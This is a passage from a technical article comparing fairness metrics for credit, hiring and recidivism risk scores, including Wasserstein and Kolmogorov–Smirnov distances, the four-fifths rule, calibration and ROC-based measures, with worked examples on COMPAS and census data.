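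The average also describes the expected gap in a single month, not the gap in the lender's total approvals over many months. Franks and Miroshnikov treat these gaps as equal, but they are equal only if the same group is ahead at every threshold the lender might use. With the two groups of four and a threshold drawn uniformly from 0 to 100, the expected gap in any month is 0.2. Over many months, the lender would approve both groups at the same rate, because the months when one group is ahead offset those when the other is.

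### Thresholds that nobody will use

W1 can be criticised for averaging over thresholds that no one would choose. An employer with two vacancies and twenty applicants has no use for a threshold of 30, but W1 counts the gap in selection rates there as much as the gap at 80. The rank-standardised distance has a similar problem because it treats every selected share of the applicants as equally likely, giving the gap when nearly everyone is hired the same weight as the gap when almost no one is.

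Averaging the rate gap uniformly over thresholds can hide a large disparity. For one lending model, *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) reports that the best balance between profit and fairness came at thresholds around 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a model like this had a rate gap of 0.20 at thresholds above 0.95 and 0.01 everywhere else. The uniform average would be about 0.02, a tenth of the gap applicants would face at a threshold of 0.98.

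Franks and Miroshnikov answer that businesses usually know which thresholds or ranks they are more likely to use, even if they have not chosen one, and can weight the average accordingly. This is a good answer if someone can justify the weights. Otherwise, the choice of weights can mask a disparity, just as rescaling can. For the twenty applicants, a developer who argued for thresholds from 20 to 60 would report an average gap of 0.1, and one who argued for 60 to 80 would report 0.2.

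Past decisions are one source of evidence. *Credit and Voting* (2024) infers lenders' thresholds from borrowers' total credit limits. For each local area and election year, it tests for jumps in the limit at five-point intervals of credit score. A jump suggests that lenders treat people on either side differently, so an auditor could put weight on the scores where jumps occur. The study tests only scores between 560 and 660, which cover 21.3% of the people in its data, so lenders may also use thresholds outside that range. Employers could use records of how many people they hired from each pool, and lenders could work out a range of thresholds from the costs of default.

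Any such evidence can go out of date because a lender's cut-off may move, for reasons that Atif and Giudici say include risk appetite, product design, market conditions and supervisory requirements. A narrow set of weights also gives a weaker guarantee than W1, because the groups can still differ at thresholds with no weight when the weighted average is zero. Auditors can reduce the scope for manipulation by fixing the weights before they see the results and reporting the unweighted distance as well.

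Analysts can also avoid choosing weights by reporting the result at every threshold. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) does this in a test of AI models that score CVs. It measures consistency, not group disparity, by calculating how often a CV changes between "fit" and "not fit" when the same model scores it again. The original cut-off of 50 was simply the middle of the scale, so the study repeated the calculation at all 91 whole-number cut-offs from 5 to 95. GPT-6 Luna had the highest rate of changes at every cut-off, so no set of weights could improve its rank. The order of JEV and GPT-6.1 Sol was less clear, because JEV had the lower rate from 22 to 73 but GPT-6.1 Sol matched or beat it at 23 of the other 39 cut-offs.

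The same check works for group disparities. Among the twenty applicants, the protected group is behind or level at every threshold, and the gap never exceeds 0.2, so no choice of weights can put that group ahead or produce an average gap above 0.2. Each of the two groups of four is ahead on part of the scale, so the weights determine which group appears disadvantaged. An auditor who cannot justify the weights should report the positive and negative parts of the gap separately.

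## Comparing people with the same outcome or circumstances

Comparing all of one group with all of another cannot show whether a disparity comes from the model or from the people it scores. Suppose eight of ten unprotected borrowers will repay a loan, but only five of ten protected borrowers will. A perfect model gives every future repayer a score of 80 and every future defaulter a score of 30. W1 between the groups is then 15 points. At a threshold of 50, the selection-rate ratio is 0.625, which fails the four-fifths rule. The developer could bring W1 to zero and the ratio to 1 by giving three protected defaulters a score of 80, but those three people would get loans they cannot repay.

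For this reason Becker and colleagues consider demographic parity an unintuitive standard in most cases. The objection applies equally to ratios and distances.

The usual objection is that recorded outcomes may reflect earlier discrimination. Suppose 40 of every 100 people in each group reoffend, but the police arrest 30 of the 40 in one group and 20 of the 40 in the other. A model that predicts arrests perfectly will rate the first group as riskier, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. An auditor who compares only people with the same arrest outcome will find no disparity. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* cites Canadian researchers who raised this concern about another risk score. They found racial gaps more consistently in the United States than in Canada, and suggested that bias in the justice system might distort measured reoffending.

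How much weight the reply deserves depends on the outcome. A missed loan payment is easier to record accurately than a crime, but a borrower may default because the lender unfairly charged them a higher interest rate.

### Distances within each outcome

Error-rate parity requires equal score distributions among people with the same true outcome. To measure departures from it, the auditor splits each group by outcome and calculates W1 separately for people with the good outcome and people with the bad one. Suppose the employer hires all twenty applicants for a trial period, and six unprotected and four protected employees do well.

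| | Unprotected scores | Protected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Did well | 50, 60, 70, 70, 80, 90 | 60, 60, 70, 70 |
| Did badly | 30, 40, 50, 60 | 20, 30, 40, 50, 50, 60 |

W1 is 9 points for everyone, 8.3 points among those who did well and 3.3 points among those who did badly. Comparing people with the same outcome therefore removes most of the gap among those who did badly, but hardly any among those who did well.

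The true-positive rate is the share of good performers whom a threshold would select, and the false-positive rate is the corresponding share of poor performers. At a threshold of 70, the true-positive rate is 4/6 for the unprotected group and 2/4 for the protected group. Dividing the two distances by the length of the scale gives the average gaps between the groups in these rates over all thresholds, about 8 and 3 percentage points.

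Equal opportunity means parity only among people with the good outcome, while equalized odds means parity within each outcome group. *findr* lets a lender train with either. It penalises the distance among non-defaulters for equal opportunity, and adds the distance among defaulters for equalized odds. *RECAST* (2026), a paper on reconstructing models from limited data, uses a similar measure called threshold-invariant equalized odds disparity, which it takes from earlier work by Chen and Wu.

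A penalty of this kind can reduce accuracy. *findr* reports a simulation of 10,000 borrowers in which one of six inputs was shifted in the unprotected group's favour. As the equalized-odds penalty increased, the model's coefficient for that input shrank towards zero, while the others changed relatively little. But the input did predict default in the simulated data, so the penalty removed some useful information.

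### Calibration and the conflict between standards

Calibration reverses the comparison by holding the score fixed and comparing outcomes. The calibration gap at a given score is the difference between the two groups' rates of the good outcome. The auditor averages the size of this gap across scores, weighting either every person or every part of the scale equally.

In the trial, one of the two unprotected employees with a score of 50 did well, and neither of the two protected ones did. At 60, one of the two unprotected employees and two of the three protected ones did well. There was no gap at 30, 40 or 70, and only one group had anyone at 20, 80 or 90. The average gap over the seventeen people at shared scores is 0.17, and about 70% of it comes from the four people with a score of 50. With finely graded scores, hardly anyone shares a score, so the auditor has to group scores into bands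 first. Becker and colleagues used 50 bands.

A calibration gap matters most when the decision-maker can see both the score and the person's group, and may therefore learn to read the same score differently for each group. But calibration is weak protection against discrimination. Becker and colleagues point out that a developer can give a group's good and bad risks the same middling score, and the scores will still be calibrated. If half of a group will certainly repay and half will certainly default, a predicted repayment rate of 50% for everyone is perfectly calibrated and useless to the good borrowers. Ordinary training also often produces calibrated scores.

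Except in special cases, such as perfect prediction or equal rates of the true outcome, a score cannot satisfy both calibration and error-rate parity. The dispute over COMPAS, the score for the risk of reoffending, shows why. ProPublica followed defendants in Broward County, Florida, for two years and counted a score of 5 or more out of 10 as higher risk. Its counts give these rates:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
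|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not rearrested | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those rearrested | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the two middle rows. The developer, Northpointe, defended the score with other measures, including calibration, and the last row is indeed nearly equal. It would have been much less equal if Black defendants, with a rearrest rate of 51%, had had the same error rates as white defendants. About 70% of the Black defendants rated higher risk would then have been rearrested, compared with 59% of the white defendants.

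In the same counts, COMPAS rated 65% of white defendants and 41% of Black defendants as low risk, a gap of 24 percentage points. If COMPAS had made errors on Black defendants at the same rates as on white defendants, and Black defendants' rearrest rate had stayed the same, it would have rated about 62% of them as low risk. On this calculation, the difference in rearrest rates raised in the base-rate objection accounts for only about 3.5 of the 24 points.

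The rest of the gap can arise even when scores are accurate, because an outcome is only a rough indicator of someone's risk. Suppose a score equals each borrower's true percentage chance of repaying. Half of the unprotected group scores 90 and half scores 60, while everyone in the protected group scores 60. W1 is 15 points between the whole groups. Among repayers it is 18 points, because the safer half of the unprotected group supplies 60% of that group's repayers. Among defaulters it is 6 points. No score could predict these borrowers' outcomes better, yet the gap is larger among repayers than between the whole groups. Within-outcome distances therefore fully answer the base-rate objection only when prediction is perfect, and *findr* reasonably treats the different standards as complementary.

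### ROC curves and cross-group comparisons

Many researchers instead compare how accurately a model ranks people within each group. They use the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at each threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random person with the good outcome scores higher than a random person with the bad one, counting ties as half. In the trial, the AUC is 0.92 for the unprotected group and 0.96 for the protected group. The model therefore ranks protected employees slightly more accurately, even though good performers average 65 in the protected group and 70 in the unprotected group.

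ABROCA, a measure common in education research, is the area between two groups' ROC curves. It is at least as large as the difference between the groups' AUCs, and larger if the curves cross. *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers and Baker, 2024) found that chance alone inflates ABROCA, even if the two curves are identical in the population. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers, 2025) found in simulations that real differences are also hard to detect. With 1,000 test cases split evenly between groups and outcomes, the test reached the usual standard of 80% power only when the groups' AUCs differed by 0.1 or more.

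A more basic limitation is that ABROCA can miss disparities that arise when the same threshold applies to both groups. Each ROC curve depends only on how the scores rank people within one group, so the same point on two curves can correspond to different thresholds. If the developer subtracted 20 points from every protected applicant's score, the protected group's ROC curve and ABROCA would not change, but at a threshold of 60 the employer would no longer select any protected applicants.

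Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, proposed the cross-group AUC, or xAUC, to detect this. It is the probability that someone with the good outcome in one group outscores someone with the bad outcome in the other. In the trial, an unprotected good performer outscores a protected poor performer with probability 0.93, and a protected good performer outscores an unprotected poor performer with probability 0.94. Subtracting the 20 points would change these probabilities to 1.0 and 0.5.

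Kallus and Zhou trained their own logistic regression on data about COMPAS defendants, with a high score meaning low risk. White defendants who did not reoffend outscored Black defendants who did in 81% of pairs, but Black defendants who did not reoffend outscored white defendants who did in only 60%. The AUCs within each group do not show this gap. They were 0.737 for Black defendants and 0.701 for white defendants, which might suggest a small advantage for Black defendants. A second type of model gave almost the same results. For a heart-disease risk score, the AUCs for women and for everyone else were both 0.768, but the cross-group figures were 0.737 and 0.795.

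If both within-outcome distances are zero, all of these ROC differences must be zero too. Every ROC curve, within a group or across groups, is computed from one score distribution for the good outcome and one for the bad outcome. Zero distances mean that the groups share both distributions, so the curves are identical.

Identical ROC curves, however, do not imply identical score distributions among people with the same outcome. Suppose all defaulters score 10, unprotected repayers score 90 and protected repayers score 60. Every repayer in either group outscores every defaulter in both, so the ordinary ROC curves are the same for both groups, and so are the cross-group curves. But W1 between the two groups of repayers is 30 points, and a lender with a threshold of 75 would refuse every protected repayer. Becker and colleagues reproduced this effect with simulated scores. As they moved the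 good-outcome scores upwards and further apart, the within-outcome distance grew, but the ROC measures did not reflect the change.

They take this as evidence that their distances are better at detecting bias. That is right for a lender whose threshold could fall anywhere. But a lender who knew how well this score separated repayers from defaulters would set the threshold between 10 and 60, where both groups' repayers are approved. The ROC measures would then be more relevant.

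Becker and colleagues also prove that the two within-outcome distances together put an upper limit on the ROC differences. The limit depends on the size of the smallest of the four combinations of group and outcome, so it can be very loose. In ProPublica's data, the smallest is white defendants who were rearrested, who make up 16% of the two groups combined. With the distances Becker and colleagues found for COMPAS, the limit doesn't rule out any possible ROC difference.

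### Results for COMPAS, income and credit

Becker and colleagues (2024) calculated all of these measures on three well-known data sets. The distances in the table are rank-standardised, meaning they average the rate gap over thresholds drawn from people's scores. The good outcomes are no rearrest, an income above $50,000 and being a good credit risk.

| Score and groups | Distance, good outcome | Distance, bad outcome | Calibration gap | ABROCA | Gap between cross-group ROC curves |
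|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, Black and white | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.034 | 0.016 | 0.273 |
| Income, women and men, sex included | 0.107 | 0.164 | 0.052 | 0.050 | 0.205 |
| Income, sex removed | 0.069 | 0.121 | 0.045 | 0.051 | 0.151 |
| Income, XGBoost, sex included | 0.057 | 0.143 | 0.050 | 0.033 | 0.129 |
| German credit, women and men, sex included | 0.083 | 0.092 | 0.291 | 0.044 | 0.133 |
| German credit, sex removed | 0.048 | 0.025 | 0.299 | 0.050 | 0.057 |

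Becker and colleagues reversed the ten-point COMPAS score so that a higher number was better for the defendant. Among people who were not rearrested, the share who would pass a randomly drawn threshold was on average 16 percentage points lower for Black defendants. The gap was nearly as large among those who were rearrested. Both distances were entirely to Black defendants' disadvantage and would rarely arise by chance (p < 0.01). The calibration gap was small and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30), as could the ABROCA value (p = 0.31). An auditor who checked only calibration and ABROCA would have missed the strong differences between the cross-group curves.

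Becker and colleagues describe the outcome as violent reoffending, but their data file of 7,214 people records general recidivism, both violent and non-violent (Barenstein, 2019, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*). ProPublica defined this as a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and some minor violations. The usage example in SCHUFA Innovation Lab's *Fairness metrics for continuous risk scores*, the software that accompanies the study, pairs the general risk score with the general outcome. The results are therefore a sound test of the general score, but they are not evidence about violent crime. Kallus and Zhou also describe their outcome as violent reoffending. Their 6,167 cases are close to the 6,172 in one of ProPublica's general samples and far above the 4,020 in its violent one, so they probably used the general outcome too.

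Barenstein found another fault in the file. ProPublica left out people it had observed for less than two years if they had not reoffended, but kept them if they had. This added 998 people who had reoffended and raised the two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake did not affect the data on people who did not reoffend, so it cannot change an ordinary W1 among them, which Becker and colleagues put at 0.152 of the length of the scale. Measures that compare outcomes among people with the same score, such as calibration, are affected more, because the extra cases raise the rearrest rate at a given score.

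The income results come from US census data on 32,561 people, 30% of whom Becker and colleagues kept for testing. For the regression that used sex as an input, 98% of the ABROCA value was in women's favour. Yet at any threshold shared by both sexes, women had lower true-positive and false-positive rates than men. This is possible because the model separated high earners from low earners better among women, but gave women lower scores than men with the same outcome. If an employer or lender applied one threshold to everyone's scores, the difference in rates, not the ABROCA result, would affect women.

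Removing sex from the income regression's inputs reduced the distances among both high and low earners, but the remaining differences were still entirely to women's disadvantage. Fair-Scoring's *Adult*, the notebook with the calculations, shows that the model kept marital status and occupation, which can carry information about sex. XGBoost, a more flexible method based on decision trees, used sex as an input. Compared with the regression without sex, its distance was still smaller among high earners but larger among low earners (0.143 compared with 0.121).

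On the German credit data, the disadvantage for women who were good risks was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.04), but the advantage that replaced it when sex was removed was not significant (p = 0.32). The calibration gaps of about 0.3 were not significant either, though they were much larger than the 0.034 for COMPAS. The test set had 300 people, so each of the 50 bands held only six people on average.

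### People in the same circumstances

An auditor can also compare people who share a characteristic that could justify a difference, such as income. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a lender that approves half of all men and half of all women.

| Income | Men approved | Women approved | Share of male applicants | Share of female applicants |
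|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Medium | 60% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Low | 40% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The selection-rate ratio of women to men is 1 overall but 0.75, 0.67 and 0.5 within the income levels, so the lender fails the four-fifths rule at every level. The overall rates are equal only because the women who apply have much higher incomes than the men. If the lender approved men at the same rates as women with the same income, it would approve only 30% of men.

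This lender violates conditional demographic parity, which requires scores or decisions to be independent of group among people with the same legitimate characteristics. To measure violations, Ghassemi and colleagues calculate a Wasserstein distance between the groups at each income level and take a weighted average. For yes-or-no decisions, W1 equals the rate gap, which is 0.2 at all three levels here, so any weights give an average of 0.2. The weights matter when the gaps differ. If the lender had a gap of 0.2 only among people with high incomes, the average would be 0.12 using women's income distribution as the weights and 0.02 using men's.

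Their second measure also treats matching by income as a transport problem. It matches men with women of the same income, measures the distance between their scores, and assigns an infinite penalty to any match between different incomes. For the lender above, this measure would be infinite, because there are too few men with high incomes to match the women. For training, Ghassemi and colleagues use a related distance with a finite penalty for differences in income. The weighted average is easier to interpret in an audit.

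Both measures also work for predictions of a quantity, such as a loan amount. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) deals only with such predictions. It likewise compares the groups separately at each value of a conditioning variable, and defines a W2 barycentre of their predictions at each one.

The result depends heavily on which characteristics count as legitimate, and Ghassemi and colleagues leave that choice to the user. If women earn less because employers discriminate against them, an audit that compares only people with equal incomes will miss the part of the disparity that results from unequal pay. The base-rate objection and the reply to it therefore apply to income as well as to the outcome. Auditors are also limited in how closely they can match people, because narrow income bands may contain only a handful of applicants from each group, while wide ones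 combine people with quite different incomes.

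## Why the two kinds of measure give different verdicts

A model can fail the four-fifths rule with a small Wasserstein distance (W1) or pass it with a large one. Both measures use the gaps between the groups' selection rates, but a ratio test divides the gap at one threshold by the unprotected group's selection rate, while W1 adds up the gaps over the whole scale without dividing them by selection rates.

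Let r(t) be the unprotected group's selection rate at threshold t and Δ(t) the rate gap. In this notation, the earlier formula for the selection-rate ratio is

ratio at t = 1 − Δ(t)/r(t)

A decision therefore passes the four-fifths rule exactly when Δ(t) ≤ 0.2·r(t), so the permitted gap shrinks as selection gets stricter. W1 does not adjust for the selection rate. A gap of 5 percentage points across ten points of the score scale adds the same amount to W1 whether nearly everyone passes at those thresholds or nearly everyone fails.

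The formula also means that a ratio can move towards 1 even if the gap stays the same size. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) gives an example from models that predict default, where the ratio compares how often each group is flagged as likely to default. In data on agricultural businesses, the ratio of partnerships to corporations was 0.653 before a fairness correction and 1.042 after it. But the share of businesses flagged rose from about 2% to between 16% and 19% for every type of business, although only 5% in the data defaulted. At those rates, the gap was roughly 0.7 percentage points both times, with corporations flagged more often before the correction and partnerships more often after it, so most of the apparent improvement came from flagging far more businesses.

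### A small distance and a failed ratio

Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the mean is 50 in the unprotected group and 48 in the protected group. The curves differ only by a shift of 2 points, so W1 is 2.

| Threshold | Selection rate, unprotected | Selection rate, protected | Gap, in percentage points | Largest gap allowed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
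| 40 | 84.1% | 78.8% | 5.3 | 16.8 | 0.94 |
| 50 | 50.0% | 42.1% | 7.9 | 10.0 | 0.84 |
| 60 | 15.9% | 11.5% | 4.4 | 3.2 | 0.73 |
| 70 | 2.3% | 1.4% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.61 |

The gap between the groups' selection rates is widest at a threshold of 49, where it is 8 percentage points and the model passes the ratio test. At a threshold of 70, the gap is less than 1 point, but the model fails the test badly. The model fails at thresholds above about 53.7, where it selects less than 36% of the unprotected group.

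The selection-rate ratio falls as the threshold rises because a larger share of the applicants who pass are close to the threshold. Lowering every score by 2 points makes an applicant fail only if they were less than 2 points above it. Among unprotected applicants who pass, 16% are that close at a threshold of 50, and 39% are at a threshold of 70.

Personnel psychologists have studied this effect for decades, usually using the standardised mean difference, which is 0.2 here. If the two curves have the same width, this equals W1 in standard deviations. Sackett, De Corte and Lievens (2009), in *Decision aids for addressing the validity-adverse impact trade-off*, tabulate the ratio for differences from 0 to 1.5, extending a table that Sackett and Wilk published in 1994. For a difference of 0.2, the ratio is 0.96 if the employer selects 90% of the majority group, 0.84 at 50% and 0.69 at 10%.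 The table is less reliable for very strict selection because its ratios come from selection rates rounded to three decimal places. For a difference of 0.1 and a selection rate of 1%, it gives a ratio of 0.80, which would pass, but unrounded rates give 0.76.

The same calculation can be reversed to find the largest W1 that still passes, again for bell curves with a standard deviation of 10.

| Share of the unprotected group selected | Largest W1 that passes, in points |
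|---|---|
| 90% | 7.0 |
| 75% | 4.2 |
| 50% | 2.5 |
| 25% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 1.2 |
| 1% | 0.8 |

The figure for 50% agrees with the limit of a quarter of a standard deviation given in *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, a course outline that summarises Sackett and Wilk's work. No single limit on W1 could replace the four-fifths rule, because the limit would have to be almost nine times higher for a lender that approves 90% of applicants than for an employer that hires 1%.

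An employer can greatly reduce the distance between two groups' score distributions and still fail the four-fifths rule. Sackett and Ellingson (1997) calculated how adding tests to a selection procedure changes the group difference. If the groups differ by one standard deviation on the first test and not at all on a second, unrelated one, the difference on the combined score is 0.71 standard deviations. With four such extra tests, it is 0.45. If the employer selects 50% of the higher-scoring group, the selection-rate ratio would rise from 0.32 with one test to about 0.65 with all five, still below the required 0.8. *Adverse Impact and Predictive Efficiency of Various Predictor Combinations* (1997) examined many combinations of tests and found that adding tests with small group differences made the overall difference substantially smaller, but most combinations still failed the rule.

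### A large distance and a passed ratio

Suppose a lender's scores have means of 60 and 50, again with a standard deviation of 10, and the lender approves everyone who scores at least 35. It approves 99.4% of the unprotected group and 93.3% of the protected group. The ratio is 0.94, as good as the best one in the previous example, although W1 is 10 points, five times as large as in that example. The ratio would stay above 0.8 until the threshold reached about 43. At a threshold of 50, it would be 0.59.

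If the lender uses the score only to refuse the riskiest applicants, most of the 10 points come from thresholds it will never use. The ratio then describes approvals better than W1 does, but it doesn't show that the lender refuses protected applicants almost eleven times as often as other applicants.

W1 is more informative if the score also sets the loan's interest rate. Suppose each extra point lowers the rate by 0.1 percentage points. Among approved applicants, the average score is 60.2 in the unprotected group and 51.4 in the protected group. Protected borrowers therefore pay about 0.88 percentage points more on average, or $88 a year on a $10,000 loan.

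### Distributions that cross

The direction of the disparity can also depend on the threshold, as it did with the two groups of four. Suppose both groups have a mean of 50, but the standard deviation is 6 in one group and 14 in the other. W1 is about 6.4 points. Half of that comes from thresholds below 50, where the group with the smaller spread has the higher selection rate, and half from thresholds above 50, where the other group does.

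| Threshold | Selection rate, narrow group | Selection rate, wide group | Gap, in percentage points | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 95.2% | 76.2% | 19 | 0.80, against the wide group |
| 50 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 4.8% | 23.8% | 19 | 0.20, against the narrow group |

The gaps in selection rate at thresholds of 40 and 60 are the same size, but the selection-rate ratio is on the borderline of the four-fifths rule at 40 and far below it at 60. The ratios differ only because the same gap is divided by a different selection rate. An auditor who compared rejection rates would instead find the larger disparity at 40, where the wide group is rejected five times as often as the narrow group. At 60, the two rejection rates are much closer.

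Differences in spread can arise even when the groups are equally able. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) analyses an employer that estimates candidates' quality less precisely in one group, perhaps because it has less experience of judging that group, although true quality has the same distribution in both. If the employer takes the highest scores, the group with less variable scores gets too few places when fewer than half of the candidates are selected, and the group with more variable scores gets too few when more than half are.

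In this model, requiring equal selection rates also raises the average quality of the people selected. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 6 in both groups. The test measures the narrow group perfectly but adds enough random error to the wide group's scores to raise their standard deviation to 14. An applicant who scores 60 then has a quality of 60 if they are from the narrow group, but an expected quality of about 52 if they are from the wide group, because much of the high score is luck. The result depends on the extra spread being error. If the wide group's abilities did vary more, its high scorers would be as good as their scores indicated, and equal selection rates would lower the average quality.

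### What each measure guarantees

Passing the ratio test at one threshold does not guarantee a small W1 or a pass at other thresholds. Passing at every threshold does limit W1, but only loosely. If the lowest possible score is zero, a group's mean score equals the area under its selection-rate curve. If the protected group's selection rate is also never higher than the unprotected group's, and never lower by more than a fifth of the unprotected group's rate, W1 is therefore at most a fifth of the unprotected group's mean score.

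With a mean of 60, the limit is 12 points, and a model can reach it. Suppose a fifth of the protected group have no credit history and score zero, while the rest have the same score distribution as the unprotected group. The ratio is then 0.8 at every threshold above zero, so the model always passes even though its W1 is 12 points. The model with means of 50 and 48 fails at many thresholds, although its W1 is only 2 points.

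The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance, the largest rate gap at any threshold, gives a more useful guarantee. Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn (2022), in *Metrizing Fairness*, call a model fair at level ε if the gap is at most ε at every threshold, which means that KS is at most ε. Ghassemi and colleagues likewise describe minimising KS as requiring fairness across the entire range of scores. A model must pass the ratio test at threshold t if KS is at most 0.2·r(t), that is, if the unprotected group's selection rate r(t) is at least five times KS. For means of 50 and 48, KS is 0.08, so the model is certain to pass at selection rates of 40% or more, which is close to the true limit of 36%.

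The KS needed to guarantee a pass gets smaller as selection gets stricter. An employer that selects 5% of the unprotected group is guaranteed a pass only if the KS is 0.01 or less, and with a KS above 0.2 a pass isn't guaranteed at any selection rate. Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn mention the four-fifths rule as one way of enforcing demographic parity, but a fixed ε is not equivalent to the rule, because the gap the rule allows changes with the selection rate.

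W1 limits how much average outcomes can differ between two groups when people with similar scores receive similar outcomes. Dwork and colleagues found a similar guarantee for systems that treat similar people similarly. Rychener and colleagues interpret each of a family of distances, including KS and W1, as the largest difference in average benefit between two groups that a certain type of rule for assigning benefits by score can produce. For KS, the benefit is all or nothing, with a single threshold. For W1, it can change by at most one unit per point of score. In the lending example, W1 is 10, so if the interest rate changes by at most 0.1 percentage points per point of score, the average rates for the two groups of applicants can differ by at most 1 percentage point. W1 doesn't limit the difference in approval rates in this way, because a threshold treats applicants just above and just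 below it differently.

The selection-rate ratio can be zero even when W1 is very small, as in the earlier example where everyone in one group scores 60 and everyone in the other scores 59.

This can happen because many people share one score. If the density of scores in at least one group never exceeds C, then

KS ≤ √(2 · C · W1)

*Bounding Kolmogorov distances through Wasserstein and related integral probability metrics* (Gaunt and Li, 2022) states this inequality as a known result, and *Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and discrepancies versus Wasserstein distances* (Pagès and Panloup, 2026) extends it to any number of dimensions. For one score, suppose the gap at some threshold is Δ. At most a share C of one group lies within each point of the scale, so in one direction from that threshold the gap can close by no more than C per point. The area under the gap curve, which equals W1, must then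 include a triangle of height Δ and length Δ/C, so W1 is at least Δ²/(2C).

The bound is too loose for most audits. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 has a maximum density of about 0.04 per point. When the means are 50 and 48, W1 is 2 and the inequality limits KS to 0.40, five times its actual value of 0.08. To be sure of a pass, the auditor would need a W1 of at most 0.125 points at a selection rate of 50%, and at most 0.005 points at 10%. Gaunt and Li also note that the inequality's bounds are typically weaker than necessary. An auditor who knows the threshold would do better to calculate the ratio directly.

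### Ratios at every threshold

Some measures keep the ratio but don't rely on one threshold. Filippi and colleagues plot each group's selection-rate ratio against the share of all applicants rejected. Each curve starts at 1, where nobody is rejected. At each point, the group's selection rate is divided by the rate of whichever group has the higher selection rate there, so when the distributions cross, both groups' ratios can fall below 0.8 on different parts of the scale.

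They then summarise the curve in two ways. If p is the share rejected, ratio(p) the group's ratio at that point, and π(p) the weight given to it,

AucDI = ∫₀¹ ratio(p) π(p) dp

PfDI = ∫₀¹ 1[ratio(p) ≥ 0.8] π(p) dp

AucDI, the area under the disparate-impact curve, is the average ratio. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so PfDI is the probability that a randomly chosen share of rejections passes the four-fifths rule. Filippi and colleagues weight every share equally in their tests and treat a value below 0.8 on either measure as a sign of bias, though they say no cut-off is perfect.

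For the twenty job applicants, if those tied at the threshold count as selected, the protected group's AucDI is 0.71 and its PfDI is 0.70, which both indicate bias. The ratio of the groups' mean scores is 0.85 and the ratio at the median is 0.83, so both ratios would pass.

The next table applies the measures to the bell-curve examples, assuming groups of equal size and equal weights.

| Scores | W1 | KS | AucDI | PfDI |
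|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means 50 and 48, for the protected group | 2.0 | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Means 60 and 50, for the protected group | 10.0 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Equal means, for the narrow group | 6.4 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Equal means, for the wide group | 6.4 | 0.19 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

AucDI passes the model with means of 50 and 48 because good ratios at lenient thresholds offset bad ones at strict thresholds. PfDI fails it because the ratio is below 0.8 for almost a third of the possible shares. PfDI doesn't measure how far the ratio is below 0.8, so a ratio of 0.79 counts the same as zero. A model with a PfDI of 0.8 can also be a serious problem for a selective employer, because it could fail whenever the employer hires fewer than 20% of applicants.

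The model with means of 60 and 50 fails both measures by a wide margin, but the lender with a threshold of 35 easily passes the four-fifths rule. That lender rejects under 4% of applicants, so it falls on the small part of the curve where the ratio is above 0.8. Filippi and colleagues accept that if a specific threshold will be used, it is better to test the decisions at that threshold. In the example with equal means, each group is behind by the same amount on half of the scale, but the two measures flag only the narrow group because, like the ratio, they are more sensitive at low selection rates.

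### Examples that defeat means and medians

Ghassemi and colleagues observe that most earlier work measured departures from demographic parity by the difference or ratio of group means. Filippi and colleagues built three pairs of artificial distributions to show what ratios based on means and medians can miss.

Their first pair has bell curves centred on 50, with standard deviations of 10 − δ and 10 + δ. The crossing example above, with standard deviations of 6 and 14, is the case δ = 4. The mean and median ratios are both 1 for every δ because the groups have the same centre. AucDI and PfDI show more bias as δ grows, and for large δ, PfDI flags both groups.

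In the second pair, one group's scores follow a bell curve centred on 50. Half of the other group's scores are centred on 20 and half on 80, and each half has a standard deviation of 10. The means and medians are again equal. If the first group's standard deviation is 5, a threshold of 65 selects 0.1% of the first group and 47% of the second. A threshold of 35 selects almost all of the first group and only 53% of the second.

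The third pair differs only among high scorers. In each group, half of the scores are centred on 30. The other half are centred on 70 in one group and on 80 in the other. The median of all the scores is close to 50, in the empty space between the peaks. About half of each group scores above it, so the median ratio is close to 1. The mean ratio is 50/55, or 0.91. But if the upper peaks have a standard deviation of 5, an employer with a threshold of 75 selects 8% of one group and 42% of the other, a ratio of 0.19.

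The mean ratio misses this because it is itself a weighted average of selection-rate ratios. For scores that start at zero, each mean is the area under a selection-rate curve, so

mean_P ÷ mean_U = ∫ ratio(t) r(t) dt ÷ ∫ r(t) dt

The weight at each threshold is the unprotected group's selection rate, so thresholds that hardly anyone passes, where ratios are usually worst, count least.

### Averaging the logarithm

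Franks and Miroshnikov also allow an auditor to average the negative logarithm of the ratio over thresholds. This logarithm is 0 at parity and about 0.22 at a ratio of 0.8. Close to parity, it is roughly Δ(t)/r(t), the gap as a share of the unprotected group's selection rate. Logarithms also suit hiring in stages because the ratios from each stage multiply, so their logarithms add.

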